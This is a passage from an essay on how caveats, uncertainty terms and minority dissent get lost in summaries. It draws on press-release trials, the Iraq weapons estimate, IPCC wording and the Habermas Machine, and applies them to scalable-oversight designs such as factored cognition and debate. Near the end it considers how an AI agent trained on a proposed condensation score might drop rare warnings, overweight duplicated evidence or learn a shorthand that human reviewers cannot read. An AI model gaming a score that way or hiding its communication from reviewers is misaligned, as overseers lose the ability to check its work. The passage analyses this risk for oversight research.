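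Even a qualifier that reaches the abstract may not influence the reader. *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (2014) reports a trial in which 300 clinicians each read one abstract. Half of the abstracts included a short, neutral account of the evidence's weaknesses. Readers' confidence in the results averaged 4.4 out of 10 with this account and 4.6 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of these readers were experts who may have assumed the weaknesses anyway. But The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes another trial with 300 clinicians, in which adding spin to an abstract made readers rate the treatment as more beneficial. Readers may pay more attention to how a claim is worded than to a warning printed near it. If so, "reduced relapse among hospital patients over eight weeks" would be safer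 than "reduces relapse" followed by a sentence on limitations.

In factored cognition, the equivalent of an enforced reporting rule would be a form that every worker has to complete, stating who was studied, for how long, how many people started and how many were counted. A program could block any answer with a blank field. Every message would be longer, and the form would cover only the qualifiers its designer had thought of. In the nearest test, Bu and colleagues prevented most of one model's loss of accuracy by telling it to keep the relationships between the numbers in a problem. An instruction was enough in that case, though it mostly hasn't been with human authors. Nobody seems to have tested an enforced form on open-ended questions.

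Editors could also check a sample of each article's citations. Baethge and Jergas recommend this and suggest asking authors for a signed statement that their quotations are correct. They note that error rates have not improved even though people have repeatedly recommended several such remedies. This is only weak evidence about whether the remedies work, because journals may not have used them.

If 8% of quotations contain a major error, an editor who checks ten has a 57% chance of finding at least one such error. But in an article with 100 quotations, that editor would find, on average, fewer than one of the eight major errors. Spot checks could identify careless authors and perhaps deter them, but most errors would remain. Spot checks might work better on AI systems. Checking one answer in ten would increase the number of tasks in a tree by roughly a tenth. If developers penalized each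 error during training, even rare checks could make the model more careful in every answer, though that too is untested.

### Caveats in press releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether more cautious press releases get less coverage, as press officers often assume. They used 312 releases from nine British press offices. Before each release went out, the researchers suggested one, both or neither of two changes, chosen at random. One change matched the headline and main claim to the evidence, so that if a study had found only a correlation, the release might say that wine "may increase" the risk of cancer. The other added a sentence explaining whether the study could show cause and effect. The press office could accept or reject the suggestions.

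The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories. They compared the randomized groups, and also compared the releases by what they actually contained when journalists received them:

| Share of news stories with | Change suggested / not suggested | Release had the feature / did not |
|---|---|---|
| A headline that matched the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
| A main claim that matched the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |
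| A statement about cause and effect | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |

Only the comparison of randomized groups is a true experiment, and there only the effect on headlines was statistically significant. But the groups' releases hardly differed. Many press officers had already written cautiously before hearing from the researchers, and they rejected about two in five of the suggested caveats. In the groups where the researchers suggested explaining whether the study could show cause and effect, 40% of releases did so, compared with 17% in the others. If a fifth of news stories repeat such a statement, that gap should produce a difference of about five percentage points in the news, which is what the trial found. The larger differences in the last column could partly reflect other characteristics of the studies or press offices.

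Caution did not detectably reduce news coverage. About 55% of press releases led to coverage whether or not the researchers had suggested a more careful claim, and releases with a statement about cause and effect got more coverage than those without one.

Four in five news stories left the statement out. If later retellings dropped it at the same rate, only 4% of second-hand accounts would include it. Careful wording of the main claim did somewhat better, raising the share of accurate main claims in the news by 28 percentage points, compared with a gain of about 20 points for the added statement.

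Publicity may also help, and it costs almost nothing. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) compared press releases from the six months after the widely reported 2014 study of exaggeration with releases from the same months a year earlier. The share that presented a correlation as a cause fell from 28% to 13%. The researchers warn that this could be natural fluctuation, and a rate of 19% in 2011 suggests that 2014 may have been an unusually bad year. They also found that about 40% of the journal articles made a causal claim from correlational evidence, so a press officer who copied one of those articles faithfully would repeat the error.

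After a debate, the judge could word the verdict like a careful headline, rewriting it to include whatever the opponent had successfully shown. If the opponent established that the trial lasted eight weeks, the answer itself would include that fact, rather than a footnote. This would take the judge a few more minutes. Debate experiments usually measure whether the judge picks the right answer, and none seems to have tested what a later user does with a verdict worded this way.

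### The Iraq estimate

Omitting doubts and dissent seriously damaged the US intelligence agencies' 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The classified estimate was about 90 pages long, and its executive summary had already dropped several qualifiers. Within days, the agencies also published a 25-page white paper for the public. The Senate's intelligence committee compared the two documents in 2004. The estimate's first main judgment began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the white paper left out "We judge that" and presented the rest as fact.

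The white paper also handled dissent badly. The Air Force's intelligence director thought that Iraq's new drones were mainly for reconnaissance, not for delivering chemical or biological weapons, but the white paper omitted this view. Most agencies believed that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. The white paper mentioned that "some analysts" disagreed, but not that they included specialists at the Department of Energy, the government's main experts on enrichment. A reader who knew who the dissenters were might have trusted them over the majority.

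The estimate would have been wrong even if it had kept every caveat. The committee concluded that most of the main judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons came largely from one informant, code-named Curveball, whose story was false.

Congress ordered intelligence reforms in 2004, and two directives followed in 2007. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analysts to cite the reports they rely on and describe the strengths and weaknesses of their sources. Directive 203 requires them to distinguish evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain their uncertainty. Since 2015, it has also assigned a probability range to each of seven terms, so that "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%.

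Analysts must keep likelihood separate from confidence, which reflects how good the basis for a judgment is. They might consider an event likely but have low confidence because the judgment depends on a single informant. A proper description of the sources would probably have alerted readers in 2002 to how much depended on Curveball.

Reviewers grade intelligence reports against these standards. The grades show whether analysts followed the standards, but not whether officials understood the reports or made better decisions. The directives apply to all the agencies, so there is no comparable group without them.

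### The climate panel's confidence terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, condenses reports of thousands of pages into short summaries, which governments approve line by line. Its authors choose one of five levels of confidence based on how much evidence there is and how far it agrees. They express probabilities in fixed terms, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. References in the summary point to the chapter sections behind each statement.

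Fixed terms and references did not prevent the panel's best-known mistake. A chapter of its 2007 report put the likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 at "very high". It cited a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 magazine article about one scientist's forecast. No published research supported it. The error was in the chapter itself, and the claim did not appear in the panel's summary. A reader who looked up the reference would have found the same date in the WWF report, and would have had to check that report's source to discover the problem.

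Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication. The panel admitted the error in January 2010, and the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, then reviewed the panel's procedures. The council found that authors had not dealt properly with the reviewers' comments, and that the panel had sometimes expressed high confidence in statements that were vague or had little evidence. It recommended that review editors fully use their existing authority to ensure that authors responded. It also wanted authors to explain how they arrived at each rating and to give probabilities only when they had enough evidence. The panel revised its guidance on uncertainty the same year.

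Readers can still misunderstand a well-founded rating. In a 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues, people in 24 countries interpreted sentences from the panel's reports. They tended to read probability terms such as "very likely" as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numbers next to the words brought their readings closer to what the panel meant.

Bonnie Wintle and colleagues found much the same in 2019 with the terms from Directive 203. They showed 924 people statements in various formats. Readers' interpretations matched the official range 32% of the time on average when they saw only the words, and 66% when the range followed in brackets. A table that readers could open, or a note that appeared when they pointed at the term, made little difference. So a separate glossary, the easiest way to define the terms, doesn't seem to be enough.

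Each worker in a tree could likewise report a numerical probability and the main reason for doubt. The numbers take up almost no space, and prover-estimator debate already requires them, but the objections take up more. If 10,000 workers at the bottom of a tree each attached a 50-word objection and nobody removed any, the person at the top would receive half a million words. One solution would be to pass on an objection only if accepting it would change the answer at the next level. The point about the missing patients might well have met that condition.

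In a debate, the system could publish the verdict with the loser's strongest objection and the judge's reason for rejecting it. This would add only a paragraph. Encouragingly, Graeber and colleagues found that a simple reminder made speakers much better at passing on how reliable a forecast was. But nobody seems to have tested whether doubts and dissents survive in a large tree, or whether people who use a debate's verdict would read them.

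### Sending the draft back to the group

The members of a group know what they meant, so they may spot a misleading summary that an outside editor would miss. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss a system that makes use of this. The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is a set of language models that looks for common ground in a small group. In the 2024 experiments, it worked like this:

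1. Up to five people each wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements.
3. Another model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and a ranked-choice count of those predictions decided which ones the group saw.
4. The participants voted, then wrote critiques of the winning draft.
5. The system revised the statement in light of the critiques. The group voted again and finally chose between the original winner and the revised one.

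Each question took about 15 minutes. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided. They also preferred the revised statements to the first drafts, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had put in.

The first drafts reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the critiques, the statements gave minority opinions more than their share. That is a bias if the aim is equal representation, but it could help find mistakes. Although the two dissenters made up a sixth of the drug panel, their point about the missing patients deserved more than a sixth of the attention.

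A group can all approve of a statement because it is vague, so approval doesn't show that the statement is accurate. The designers also deliberately left aside whether the opinions were well informed. And a statement of common ground isn't designed to record what people still disagree about. The drug panel would have needed to ask each of its two dissenters whether the draft gave their reason correctly, rather than whether they approved of it.

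With 1,000 participants, nobody can easily check whether the statement is based on opinions that people actually expressed. Tessler and colleagues call this a scalable oversight problem and suggest two ways to tackle it. A language model could criticize the summary, since an earlier experiment found that AI critiques helped people notice more flaws in summaries. The organizers could also divide the 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten and find common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statement at every level. Tessler and colleagues expect this to be easier to verify than a single summary of everything, but they have not tested it.

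Summarizing in small groups can lose a minority view whose holders are spread across the groups. Suppose 1,000 residents sit at random at 100 tables of ten, and a table's statement mentions a view only if at least three members hold it. The same three-in-ten rule applies when tables are combined into clusters and clusters into a final statement. A view held by 10% of residents will be mentioned by about seven tables and has only about a 0.2% chance of reaching the final statement. A view held by 15% has about an even chance, and one held by 20% is almost certain to appear. Separately counting how many of the 1,000 residents hold each view is a simple check that would catch the loss.

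Computer time is cheap compared with trained facilitators. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, note that each extra participant in an AI-assisted deliberation adds little cost. They also acknowledge that it is difficult to summarize thousands of contributions while preserving minority views.

In factored cognition, a worker who combined several answers could send the result back to the workers who supplied them. The relapse subgroup could then have replied that its figure left out some patients. This would roughly double the number of messages. Human workers might have moved on or forgotten the details, but a system could save a copy of each AI worker to question later, as in cross-examination. Seeing the group's conclusion might persuade workers to stop objecting. Asking them only "Does this misstate what you found?" would reduce that risk, but the system should still keep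 each original answer. The evidence from the Habermas Machine comes from people discussing public questions, and nobody seems to have tried the procedure in a tree of separate research tasks.

### Condensing a body of research

Returning drafts doesn't help when there is too much evidence to read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI agents could condense a large body of safety research into a few new studies, and they propose a way to score the result. A separate agent would see only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. More accurate predictions would earn a higher score, and developers could train agents to produce condensed versions that score well. People would then have much less to check. Bowkis and colleagues list this as an idea for future research and report no results.

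The proposal resembles Fisher's sufficient statistic, except that the quantity of interest is what the papers concluded. If all the papers share a false assumption, an agent could predict every conclusion perfectly and learn nothing about whether the next AI system is safe. The condensed version might not even mention the assumption, because stating it would not improve the score if the predicting agent already takes it for granted.

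Rare warnings could disappear too. If 97 of 100 papers found no danger, an agent that always predicted "no danger" would be right 97% of the time, but the three exceptions might be the only papers that would change anyone's decision. The agent would also have a reason to give duplicated evidence extra space. If three papers reported the same patients from one trial, predicting their result would earn credit three times.

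The score also depends on what the predicting agent has to predict. If it only has to predict whether the drug reduced relapse, the condensed version needs only the answer "yes" and can omit the hospital setting, the eight-week period and the missing patients. The agent may be able to guess some conclusions without the condensed version, so researchers would need to compare its predictions before and after reading it. An agent trained on this score might also learn a shorthand that another model could interpret but a human reviewer could not.

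Debate could supply better questions. An opponent who had read the original papers would question the predicting agent, and would win by finding an important question that the condensed version led the agent to answer wrongly. Asking how many patients had left the trial, for example, would expose the gap immediately. In a tree of workers, someone who had seen only the short answer could face similar questions about the full one. Both methods would need at least one extra agent with access to all the evidence, and neither would reveal a mistake that the original papers shared.

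Researchers could test the idea on a collection of older drug trials, including some whose conclusions were overturned by later, larger trials. Agents would condense the collection without access to the later results. Doctors would then choose treatments using the condensed version, an ordinary summary or the original abstracts. The researchers would score each format by how often doctors using it chose the treatment that the later trials supported.
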